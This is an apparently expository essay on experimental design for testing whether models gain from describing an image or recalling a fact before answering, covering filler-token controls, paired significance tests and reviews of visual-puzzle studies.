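More recent models may lose less accuracy when they describe an image without seeing the question. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four vision-language models answer benchmark questions from the image and, separately, from their own descriptions, written without seeing the question. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions, depending on the model, and the two scores rose and fell together across benchmarks. That supports using these descriptions as a rough stand-in for what a model sees. But losses and gains on different questions may cancel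 out in an average, so an experimenter who wants to explain individual failures still has to compare the conditions question by question.

In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) argue that the first stage should extract what the question needs, not just caption the image. The small describers they trained to do this scored about four points higher on MMStar than describers trained only to write captions. They also fixed a weakness in Prism, where the reasoner writes the notes, so changing the reasoner also changes what the describer looks for. They had Qwen3-8B write all the notes in advance and reused them in every condition.

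If the budget allows, it's worth running both kinds of description. When the question-aware version does much better, the model can identify the relevant fact but doesn't report it without being given the question. The performance-plan task illustrated this problem of noticing.

### Keeping the inference out of the description

A description can also include the answer. If the first call returns "the Perito Moreno glacier, in Argentina", the second call only has to copy the answer. The two-call condition is then a chain of thought spread over two conversations, and the experimenter can't tell which step benefited from the separation.

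Qiao and colleagues give an example question about which of two beakers of solution has the higher concentration of particles. According to their model's description, both beakers hold 40 mL and contain a similar number of particles, but those in Solution B are "clustered more densely, suggesting a higher concentration". Equal volumes and similar numbers would mean roughly equal concentrations, so the reasoner should have chosen "neither" based on the description. It chose Solution B, which was the correct answer. The describer had already drawn that conclusion, and the reasoner followed it despite the volumes and particle numbers in the same description.

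An instruction such as "Report only what you can see or read, and do not draw conclusions from it" should make descriptions less likely to contain the answer. The instruction has to be general, because "Do not say which country it is in" would prevent the leak for the glacier but also reveal the question, so the description would no longer be question-blind. Even a general instruction can stop the model from naming what it recognises. Naming a glacier from the shape of its ice front is itself a conclusion, so a cautious model may write only "a large glacier beside a lake". A prompt can avoid this by asking the model to name any person, place or object it recognises. Some descriptions will still contain the answer, and the experimenter should report what share of them do.

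When a question has several images, the model should also describe each one in a separate call. Suppose it has to pick which of four photographed glaciers is in a different country from the rest. If it describes all four in one call, it may write that the first three are in Patagonia and the last is in Iceland, which solves the puzzle before the reasoning stage begins. For this reason, Wang, Huang and colleagues, whose puzzles depend on a rule that several pictures share, had the model describe each picture separately.

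Describing each picture separately can miss features that matter only by contrast. A model that sees a single pattern of lines has no reason to mention that one corner is slightly rounded, although this may be what distinguishes the pattern from the next one. Wang, Huang and colleagues partly made up for this by telling the describing model to attend to things people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. Their one-stage condition used the standard task without the description step, so it lacked this advice, and some of their gain might come from the advice rather than from describing the pictures separately. Adding the same advice to the one-stage prompt would show how much.

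### The same model or a stronger one

To find out whether a model can do both steps at once, the same model should describe the image and answer the question. If a stronger model writes the description and a weaker one reasons from it, the test instead measures how many of the weaker model's mistakes come from what it sees. Wang, Huang and colleagues used both arrangements. If the pair does almost as well as the strong model alone, the weaker model did worse mainly because of its perception.

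Yang, Chen and colleagues start with the questions a model got wrong. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, describe the images without seeing the questions. The first model then tries again, once with the description alone and once with the image as well. If any attempt succeeds, they count the mistake as one that better perception could fix. They also have the weaker model describe the image and a stronger one answer. They count a success here only if the stronger model can also answer from the image, so that they don't blame the weaker model's reasoning for errors on questions neither model can answer.

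Accepting either attempt protects the measurement against poor descriptions, but it gives the model up to four new tries at each question it failed. A model guessing on four-option questions would get at least one of four independent tries right about 68% of the time. The experimenter could correct for this by repeating the original question the same number of times and counting how many mistakes disappear anyway.

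A stronger describer is also more likely to add knowledge that isn't in the image. It may name the province and the national park as well as the glacier, so the instruction against drawing conclusions becomes more important. Using a much weaker describer to save money is also risky, although Qiao and colleagues concluded that perception depends little on the size of the language model. Endo and Yeung-Levy found that shrinking the describer's language model from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowered scores by 15 points on tasks like those in its training and by 7 points on MMStar. The drop was often as large as the one from shrinking the reasoner.

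### Getting a direct answer from a model that reasons by default

The direct-answer condition is the hardest to enforce. Some models reason before every reply unless the user switches this off in the provider's settings. An instruction such as "Reply with the country's name and nothing else" restricts only the visible reply, so the experimenter also needs the count of reasoning tokens for every response.

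Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) describes a set-up for mathematics problems. The prompt tells the model to answer immediately, without explanation or reasoning. Ten solved problems come before the real question, laid out as earlier messages in which the model answered each with only a number. Where the provider allows it, Greenblatt also prefills the model's reply, writing its first word, "Answer:", so that the model can only continue from there. For other models, the word goes at the end of the user's message.

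Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so it needed extra measures. For the two-hop questions, Greenblatt marked any response with reasoning as wrong, prefilled the reply, limited it to 20 tokens, and used 20 solved examples, which made the model reason much less often.

This could have made the model's score too low. The arrangement is unlike normal use, and a model may do worse on a format that was rare in its training. The marking rule also counts some correct answers as errors. In Greenblatt's arithmetic tests, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% when filler text followed the problem, although the same filler helped the Claude Opus models a lot. Greenblatt found elsewhere that some filler settings made Gemini models return reasoning much more often, which may explain part of the drop.

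The score could also be too high. Greenblatt reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and the model may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a bit under a 10% chance that this significantly inflated the results. Gemini 3 Pro was at or near chance on four-hop questions, and it should have done much better with hidden reasoning. Raising the 20-token limit also made little difference.

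Counting every response that contains reasoning as wrong can make the direct score too low. This is cautious if the experimenter wants to show that a model can combine facts without writing, as Greenblatt did, but it exaggerates the two-step gain if the experimenter wants to show that the model needs two steps. Suppose a model returns reasoning on 10 of 100 questions and gets 50 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy without reasoning is between 50% and 60%. Counting the ten as wrong gives 50%, while dropping them gives about 56%, which is a fair estimate only if the model reasons equally often on easy and hard questions. The experimenter can report the whole range, or ask those ten questions again until the model answers without reasoning.

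The solved examples both discourage the model from reasoning and show it what kind of answer to give. To keep the comparison fair, each of the other conditions should include the same example questions, with solutions written in the format used in that condition.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The recognition and inference questions, asked separately | Whether the model fails to combine steps it can do alone |
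| Free chain of thought | Direct answer | Whether any kind of writing helps |
| One response, recognition then immediate answer | Direct answer | Whether writing down only the recognised fact helps |
| One response, recognition then reasoning | Free chain of thought | Whether prescribing the order adds anything |
| Two calls, input kept | One response, recognition then reasoning | Whether it helps to finish the description before starting on the question |
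| Two calls, input withheld | Two calls, input kept | Whether the description contains everything the answer needs |
| Oracle facts | Two calls, input kept | How much the model loses through its own recognition errors |
| Oracle facts | Direct answer | Whether having the fact in the prompt helps when the model writes no reasoning |

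## Measuring the gain and ruling out other causes

Every condition uses the same questions, so an experimenter can compare two prompts question by question as well as by total score. In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions once with the direct-answer prompt and once with a two-step prompt.

| | Two-step answer right | Two-step answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 90 | 10 | 100 |
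| Direct answer wrong | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 50% with the direct prompt to 62% with the two-step prompt, a two-step gain of 12 points. Both prompts gave the same result on 156 of the 200 items, so the gain comes from the other 44. The model got 34 of those right only with the two-step prompt and 10 right only with the direct prompt, a net difference of 24 items.

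### Whether the gain could be luck

If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 44 items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 44 tosses of a coin, and we'd expect a split near 22 and 22. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 576 / 44 ≈ 13.1

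If the prompts were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value of 13.1 or more about 3 times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for this gain.

Software offers several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version and against a "continuity correction" that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, because both miss too many real differences. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients had a complete response only after a treatment and 6 had one only before it. The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the treatment did nothing, is 0.033 with the plain formula and 0.053 with the exact test. The choice of version matters in close cases like this, but every version gives a p-value below 0.001 in the invented example.

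McNemar's test doesn't give the size of the gain, so we also need an interval. Each item scores +1 if only the two-step answer was right, −1 if only the direct answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, 0.12, or 12 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for paired comparisons as the standard deviation of these scores (0.45) divided by the square root of the number of items (√200 ≈ 14.1), which is about 3.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from about 6 to about 18 points. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different gain. A true gain anywhere between 6 and 18 points fits the data reasonably well, but a gain of zero does not.

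Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give a much wider interval, from about 2 to 22 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a model tends to get the same questions right under both prompts, and comparing the scores question by question removes that shared variation.

These intervals assume that averages follow a bell curve. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that such methods usually understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. For 200 questions, it's worth checking the result with a method that relies less on this assumption, such as Newcombe's interval. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses that interval to compare two prompts on the same items. Here, Newcombe's interval is 5.6 to 18.2 points, almost the same as before.

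### Repeated runs and repeated tests

A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged 18 flawed items twice with the same prompt. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18.

We can't say that the two-step prompt "fixed" the 34 items in the example, since some of them would have been answered correctly on a second run of the direct prompt. Running the two-step prompt only on the direct prompt's failures would also be a mistake, because the experimenter would see 34 of 100 failures turn into successes but miss the 10 successes that turned into failures.

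Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Miller calculates that, under simple assumptions about difficulty, a test of 198 questions would detect a difference of 13.2 points 80% of the time with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the difference needed to tell two typical models apart on 164 coding questions as about 12 points if the analysis ignores pairing, about 8 if it uses pairing, and only 2 to 4 if it also averages over many answers.

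The analysis has to use one average per question for the repeated answers. Treating ten answers to each of 200 questions as 2,000 independent observations makes the confidence interval too narrow. Treating related items, such as ten photographs of one glacier, as independent has the same effect. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that handles such clusters and runs paired tests from a table of results for each item. Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this can change the model's average score.

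An experimenter who runs all the conditions has about eight comparisons to make. If the prompts had identical effects and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction deals with this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. The invented gain would easily pass, since its p-value of 0.0003 is well below 0.05/8. When Chandrahas applied the correction to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant.

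### Extra computation

A gain too large to be luck can still have a cause other than separating recognition from inference, such as the extra computation that comes with writing more text. To test for this, the experimenter can keep the direct-answer prompt and add text with no new information, either filler tokens or more copies of the question.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested filler and repeats on 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems that the models had to answer immediately. The filler was again a count to 300, and in the repeat condition the problem appeared five times.

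| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

Opus 4.5 gained about 6 points from either addition, and a paired test puts the probability of a gain that large by chance below one in a million. A two-step prompt that raised its accuracy by 6 points on these problems would therefore have helped no more than adding a count to 300. GPT-4o gained nothing from either addition. Qwen3 gained clearly from repeats, but its gain from filler could have been chance, so someone who tested only filler would wrongly conclude that extra tokens don't help Qwen3.

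The problems are heavy on arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that the gains might be limited to it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains on a wider set of tasks with two open models. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% on giving the last letter of the capital of a named Indian state, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The gain from filler varies so much between tasks and models that an experimenter has to measure it on the same questions as the two-step gain.

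The type and amount of filler matter too. For Opus 4.5, strings of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting. But Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones on a task that required adding a number to a recalled fact. Too much filler can also hurt. In Greenblatt's tests, Sonnet 4 scored 35.6% with a count to 100 and 32.6% with a count to 3,000. Testing only one badly chosen filler would make extra computation look less important than it is, so it's better to try two or three lengths.

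The filler's position matters even more, since Brauer and colleagues found no gain when it came before the question. The control should therefore put the filler where the recognised facts would be, which in a one-response prompt is between the question and the answer. In a two-call prompt, the description often comes before the question, so extra computation is a less likely cause of a gain there, although Brauer and colleagues tested only text.

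Filler in the prompt also differs from a written recognition step because the model only reads the filler, but writes the step with one pass per token. Filler that the model writes itself would be a closer match. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write the filler, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

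The experimenter then has to compare the two-step prompt with the control directly. Suppose that in the invented example, the direct prompt with filler gets 112 of the 200 items right, gaining 28 and losing 16 relative to the plain direct prompt. McNemar's statistic is 3.3, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. The two-step prompt beat filler by only 12 items. If 30 items favoured the two-step prompt and 18 favoured filler, the statistic for that comparison is 3.0, which is also below 3.84. These data therefore can't establish that the two-step prompt is better than filler, even though only the two-step prompt gained significantly over the plain direct prompt.

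### Gains on questions with only one fact

Gekhman and Herzig tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that written reasoning helped all three recall simple facts. Nearly all of their 2,000 questions needed only one fact, such as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. One set had labels marking some questions as needing several steps or some reasoning. Switching reasoning on helped no more with these than with the simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

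*Thinking to Recall* includes experiments that separate the effect of extra computation from that of related facts, and these are good models for the controls in a two-step test. To isolate extra computation, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the same sets. The repeated sentence therefore accounted for most of the gain on a single attempt. The real reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model had many attempts at each question.

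The researchers call the effect of related facts factual priming. For example, the model failed a question about the 10th king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded after listing the previous kings. To test this more generally, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length.

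Both effects could inflate a two-step gain, because a model that writes "the Perito Moreno glacier, which ends in Lake Argentino" has made Argentina easier to recall. Testing the inference question with and without room to write shows how much of the gain this could explain. If writing adds 12 points on the combined questions and 8 on the inference questions, the difficulty of combining the steps explains at most about 4 points. This check needs questions that the experimenter has not already screened for correct inference, because a model that gets every inference question right cannot improve.

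### A clearer task

An irrelevant first step tests whether the two-step prompt helps only by making the task clearer or by encouraging the model to look at the photograph more carefully. The prompt "First write down how many people are in the photograph, then immediately give the country's name" has the same structure as the recognition prompt, but its first answer doesn't identify anything. Questions about the weather or the plants would be unsuitable because they would give the model clues to the country.

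If the irrelevant step produces the same gain as the recognition step, then naming the glacier did not cause the gain. The cause could be the clearer structure or the extra tokens, and the filler condition separates these. The irrelevant step might also distract the model and make it less accurate than when it answers directly. The two-step prompt could then beat the irrelevant step without improving on the direct answer, so the experimenter should compare both with the direct answer.

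Greenblatt ran a similar check after a reader suggested that the instructions about filler might have led the model to try harder. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the original prompt, which explained that the filler gave it extra space. It scored 50.4% without that explanation and 51.1% when the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens". When the prompt told the model to expect filler but included none, it scored 45.8%, about the same as in the ordinary no-filler condition, so the gain came from the numbers themselves.

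A model that reasons by default may also do better with reasoning on simply because it had more practice in that mode during training. Gekhman and Herzig tested this by switching reasoning on and replacing the reasoning text with a single "Let me think." The model did worse than with the full-length repetition, so having reasoning on could not explain the whole gain.

### Mere length

The two-step prompt and free chain of thought both produce meaningful text, but one response may be much longer. A model that writes 300 words about the photograph before it reasons has more opportunity to find the answer than one that writes 60 words. It might have done just as well with 300 words of unstructured reasoning.

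To match the token budget, the experimenter can give both conditions the same maximum length. A model may still stop early, so the experimenter should also record how many tokens each response used. If the two-step responses are still longer, telling the model to write at least a certain amount in the other condition can narrow the gap. The experimenter can also compare accuracy among responses of similar length, with some caution, because models tend to write more about questions they find hard.

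On one of the two sets of questions in *Thinking to Recall*, the benefit of repeating "Let me think." grew until the input reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. A two-step prompt may therefore beat a long chain of thought only because it is shorter, and testing at a single matched length could miss this.

### Facts the model ignores

A model that still has the photograph can ignore the description, in which case the gain has some other cause. The control replaces the recognised fact with one from another item. For example, the second call of a two-call prompt shows the photograph of Perito Moreno with the description "This photograph shows the Great Aletsch Glacier". The Great Aletsch Glacier is in Switzerland.

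If accuracy with swapped descriptions stays at the two-step level, the content of the description did not produce the gain. If the model often answers "Switzerland", it is using the text. An answer of "Argentina" on a single item is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the description, or may have noticed that it was wrong and discarded it. The experimenter should also choose swaps that change the answer, since a description of another Argentine glacier would leave it the same.

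*Thinking to Recall* reports related evidence from mistakes the model made on its own. On one set of questions, 41.4% of responses whose intermediate facts were all correct ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of responses with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same question. This suggests that the model uses the facts it writes, though only changing those facts experimentally can establish the cause.

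Even filler can pass a version of this test. Brauer and colleagues took the internal states that DeepSeek V3 had computed at the filler positions for one question and inserted them while the model answered another. With 100 dots as filler, it gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

### A second chance

A model with room to write can consider several answers and choose between them, and a two-call prompt lets it process the photograph twice. To test whether a second chance is enough to explain the gain, the experimenter can run the direct prompt several times and take the most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, and the errors are independent, a majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, voting lowers accuracy on questions where the chance is below 50%.

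If the experimenter instead counts a question as solved when any attempt is right, the two-step prompt must get the same number of attempts.

The gains in *Thinking to Recall* hold up in such a comparison. With 100 attempts at each question, the models found more right answers with reasoning than without it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked at eight answers to each question and found that models trained to reason got a larger share of them right. If reasoning helped by adding variety, the answers should have become less consistent. A second chance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that reasoning helps with recall, but an experimenter still has to test for this with a two-step prompt on other kinds of question.

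### What each pattern of results supports

Together, the component questions and the controls distinguish five explanations for failure on a combined question.

| Explanation | Component questions | Two-step prompt compared with direct answer | Other results that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing recognition | Recognition wrong, inference right | Little or no gain | Oracle facts raise accuracy a lot |
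| Missing inference | Recognition right, inference wrong | Little or no gain if the answer follows immediately | Oracle facts don't help |
| Failure to do both together | Both right | Clear gain | Filler, repeats, an irrelevant first step and voting all leave accuracy near the direct-answer level; swapped facts remove the gain; oracle facts help without any reasoning |
| Too little computation | Both right | Clear gain | Filler or repeats produce a similar gain |
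| Prompt effect | Both right | Gain that changes with the wording | An irrelevant first step or a clearer direct prompt produces a similar gain |

A real set of questions will usually contain several of these patterns. In the invented example, the 34 gained items might include ten that filler also solves and five that a clearer question solves. So it helps to report how many items fit each pattern as well as the averages, provided the experimenter has run each item often enough to know its result is stable.

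Claims about one pass need to distinguish too little computation from an inability to combine recognition and inference. A model given filler still answers in a single pass, so if filler closes the whole gap between the ordinary direct answer and the two-step prompt, the model did combine them in one pass once it had enough computation. That result is evidence against the claim that the model can't do both in one pass, even though the two-step prompt clearly beat the ordinary direct answer.

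### One prompt and every prompt

The interval of 6 to 18 points covers the uncertainty from the choice of questions and the model's randomness, but not from the choice of prompts. With different wording, the same model could have a gain outside that range.

Gemini 3 Pro's results on Greenblatt's generated arithmetic problems show how much the baseline depends on the prompt. Answering immediately, the model scored 53% with a plain prompt, 32% with filler, and 68% when the problem appeared ten times. If a two-step prompt had scored 65%, it would have beaten the plain prompt by 12 points and filler by 33, but fallen 3 points short of repeats. Only the comparison with repeats would show that the model didn't need two steps to score that high.

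Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, gave four reasoning models factual questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The instruction is unnecessary for mathematics, but the models didn't do their best reasoning about stored facts without it. A free chain of thought without the instruction would therefore be a weak baseline for a two-step prompt.

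Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model produces it in response to at least one of two prompts that recreate the fact's original context, and as known if the model correctly answers all four differently worded questions about it. By these definitions, leading models such as GPT-5 stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without reasoning they did not know between a quarter and a third of them. Models also often recognised the answer among several options when they could not produce it themselves.

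In a two-step test, one prompt that reliably gets a right answer without written reasoning or a shortcut is enough to show that a model can combine the steps silently. To show that it can't, every possible prompt would have to fail, and nobody can try them all. Experimenters can only try a range of direct prompts, including ones with repeats and filler, and report how thoroughly they searched.

The direct prompt needs as much tuning as the two-step prompt. If a researcher tries twenty versions of the two-step prompt and one version of the direct prompt, the gain partly measures the researcher's effort. Picking the best of the twenty by its score on the test questions also overstates its accuracy, because some of its lead will be luck. The solution is to choose both prompts on a separate set of questions and to use the 200 test questions only after the wording is final.

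## Results with images

Researchers have tried two-step prompts on many kinds of images, from abstract puzzles to product videos. The gains ranged from none to more than 60 points, and researchers who found similar gains have explained them in opposite ways. Most of these tasks can be solved from what the images show, whereas the glacier question also needs a stored fact about the pictured thing.

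### Puzzles described one picture at a time

Wang and colleagues split visual puzzles into a describing stage and a solving stage, and used three sets of puzzles. In Mini-ARC, a model sees pairs of small coloured grids, each pair showing an input and its output, and has to produce the output for a new input. In Bongard-LOGO, it sees one group of line drawings that share a concept and another group that lack it, and has to place a new drawing in the right group. In ACRE, it sees six arrangements of objects, some of which make a pink board light up. For each of four new arrangements, it has to say whether the board will light up, whether it will stay dark, or whether the evidence doesn't settle the question.

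Wang and colleagues compared the one-stage and two-stage conditions described earlier. The descriptions came either from the model that solved the puzzles or from a stronger one.

| Puzzles | Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model alone | Weaker model describes, then solves | Stronger model describes, weaker one solves | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | o1 | 8.05% | 20.13% | 31.54% | 52.03% |
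| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.05% | 20.13% | 32.89% | 34.22% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | o1 | 62% | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93% |

The same-model gains are 11 to 13 points. On Mini-ARC, the percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 149 without the descriptions and 30 with them. Even if GPT-4o had used the descriptions to solve 30 new puzzles but failed all 12 it had originally solved, McNemar's statistic would be 18²/42 ≈ 7.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The Bongard-LOGO gain is less certain. That test probably had 100 puzzles. If so, the gain would just pass McNemar's test if 21 puzzles were solved only with the descriptions and 10 only without them, but it would fail with 22 and 11.

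How much the ACRE gain shows depends on how the researchers scored the predictions. Each prediction has three possible answers, so if they scored each one separately, random guessing would get about 33%. LLaVA-1.5 would then have gone from below chance to chance, which is hardly evidence that it solved more puzzles. If a puzzle counted only when all four predictions were right, guessing would get about 1%, and the gain would be much stronger evidence.

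The mixed pairs give stronger evidence that perception was the problem. With GPT-4o's descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 closed 85% of the gap between its own score and GPT-4o's, so it could evidently reason about the puzzles once it had good descriptions. Wang and colleagues reported only this mixed pair in December 2025 and added the others in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

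The Mini-ARC pairs are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions brought GPT-4o within 1.3 points of Claude's own score, but o1's descriptions left it 20 points behind o1. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had seen Mini-ARC in training, because it scores higher than Claude on Mini-ARC but lower on the related ARC-AGI puzzles. The gap could also arise because o1 reasons better than GPT-4o. And o1's 52.03% doesn't correspond to a whole number of puzzles out of 149, so its score may come from a different set.

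These models are old, with LLaVA-1.5 dating from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). But leading models reason at length before answering these puzzles, so the score is little evidence of what a model can do in a single pass.

### Where the puzzle solvers went wrong

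To find out why the models failed, Wang and colleagues read the reasoning the models wrote for 50 puzzles from Mini-ARC, 100 from Bongard-LOGO and 50 from ACRE. They assigned each failure to perception (misreading the examples or the test picture) or to reasoning (finding the wrong rule or misapplying the right one).

| Puzzles read | One stage: perception errors | One stage: reasoning errors | Two stages: perception errors | Two stages: reasoning errors |
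|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, 50 | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

Perception errors account for 103 of the 120 one-stage failures, or 86%. This share is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A misread grid therefore counted as a perception error even if the model would have missed the rule anyway. The two-stage results suggest that this happened often. On Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO together, GPT-4o made 34 fewer perception errors with descriptions but solved only 18 more puzzles, because it made 16 more reasoning errors.

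Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the categories also takes some judgment. In one of their examples of a perception error, the model wrote that all the cells with the value 3 had stayed in place between an input grid and its output, when they had moved. Noticing the movement requires comparing two grids, which another reader might have called reasoning.

The samples are small, but the main contrast is large. LLaVA-1.5 failed only 9 of 50 ACRE puzzles when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for it, and all 9 failures were reasoning errors.

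### Does the same-model gain come only from better perception?

Wang and colleagues argue that it must, because each description covers a single picture and so can't give away a rule that appears only across pictures. The solving stage therefore has as much reasoning left to do as before. This part of the argument is sound, and it's a strength of the design. However, it only rules out that the descriptions did some of the reasoning, and descriptions can help in other ways.

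One interpretation is that the model had an ability it wasn't using. The same GPT-4o described the pictures and failed to solve the puzzles from them. If it can correctly report a grid shown alone, it could perceive that grid all along, but it failed to apply this ability to many pictures while also looking for a rule. You could still call this a perception bottleneck, as Wang and colleagues do, but it's a different problem from being unable to perceive a single grid and might need a different remedy.

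The extra text is another possible explanation. The model writes a description of every picture before it starts on the puzzle, and the filler experiments in the previous section showed that additional tokens can raise accuracy even when they contain nothing useful. The extra advice in the describing prompt may also have helped. For Mini-ARC, the model was asked to describe the shape and location of objects, any additional patterns and the dominant colours, and was told that its observations would help another model discover transformation rules.

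Wang and colleagues ran one control, in which they repeated the solving stage with the descriptions alone. GPT-4o scored 70% on Bongard-LOGO this way, compared with 62% from the pictures alone and 73% from both. LLaVA-1.5 scored 32% on ACRE, compared with 22% from the pictures alone and 34.5% from both. Wang and colleagues reason that if longer input or the mixture of text and images had caused the gain, having both should have been much better than having text alone. The control is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on seeing the pictures again during solving. It doesn't separate better perception from extra computation, because the model had written just as much text with or without the pictures.

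It is also unclear how much of the Mini-ARC result is about vision. The describing prompt explains that 0 is the background and that different values stand for different colours, and the sample description lists cells by value, row and column. This suggests that the model read the grids as arrays of numbers. The sample also contains mistakes. The puzzle's rule depends on where a yellow cell (value 4) sits in a two-by-two block, and the description puts that cell in the top right corner instead of the bottom left. Similar mistakes in other descriptions would help explain why perception errors remained the largest group in the two-stage condition.

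Four more controls would go a long way towards deciding the matter:

1. Ask the model what a particular picture contains, once when it sees the picture alone and once when it sees the whole puzzle. The contents of a Mini-ARC grid are known exactly, so a program could mark the answers. If accuracy is the same both times, better perception can't explain the gain. If it's higher for the picture alone, Wang and colleagues are right that the one-stage condition makes the model perceive less.
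2. Give the model the whole puzzle in one request, with the same advice, and ask it to describe every picture before solving. If this matches the two-stage score, separate requests weren't necessary.
3. Replace the descriptions with filler of the same length. Any gain that survives comes from extra computation.
4. Supply perfect descriptions written by a program. The failures that remain are then failures of reasoning, or of reading text.

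To test a single forward pass, the experimenter would also have to add a condition in which the model answers immediately.

### Little change on ordinary image questions

Yang and colleagues, in *Perception or Reasoning?* (October 2026), ran a similar comparison on a much wider range of questions and found no gain. They tested Qwen3-VL in 2B and 4B versions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B. The four models did 0.1 to 3.4 points worse on average from their own descriptions alone than from the images. The test used 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks, so a score on one benchmark is uncertain by about 7 points either way, but the averages are much less uncertain.

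The model could reason freely in writing whether it had the image or the description. The same instruction told it to think first and then give its final answer, and it could use up to 4,096 tokens. A model that benefits from writing down what it sees could therefore do so in either condition. Yang and colleagues didn't test direct answers, so the average loss of a few points is no evidence against a gain from writing first.

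The result is harder to reconcile with the puzzle results, because Wang and colleagues also allowed written reasoning in both conditions. Withholding the image can't explain the difference either, since their models gained 8 and 10 points from text alone. The difference most likely comes from the kind of question. A Bongard-LOGO or ACRE puzzle has many pictures, and describing them separately gives each its own request. A typical benchmark question has only one image, so showing it to the model separately helps little.

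GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. In Qiao and colleagues' Prism experiments, it lost 0.6 points on general image questions when it worked from its own descriptions, but it gained 11 and 12 points on the puzzles, so the model's age can't be the only factor. The puzzle-specific advice in Wang and colleagues' prompts may also matter. So may the visual detail that a model loses by putting an image into words, which could cancel out gains elsewhere in an average. If the main explanation is right, the two-step gain should grow with the number of pictures in a puzzle, which an experimenter could test by varying that number.

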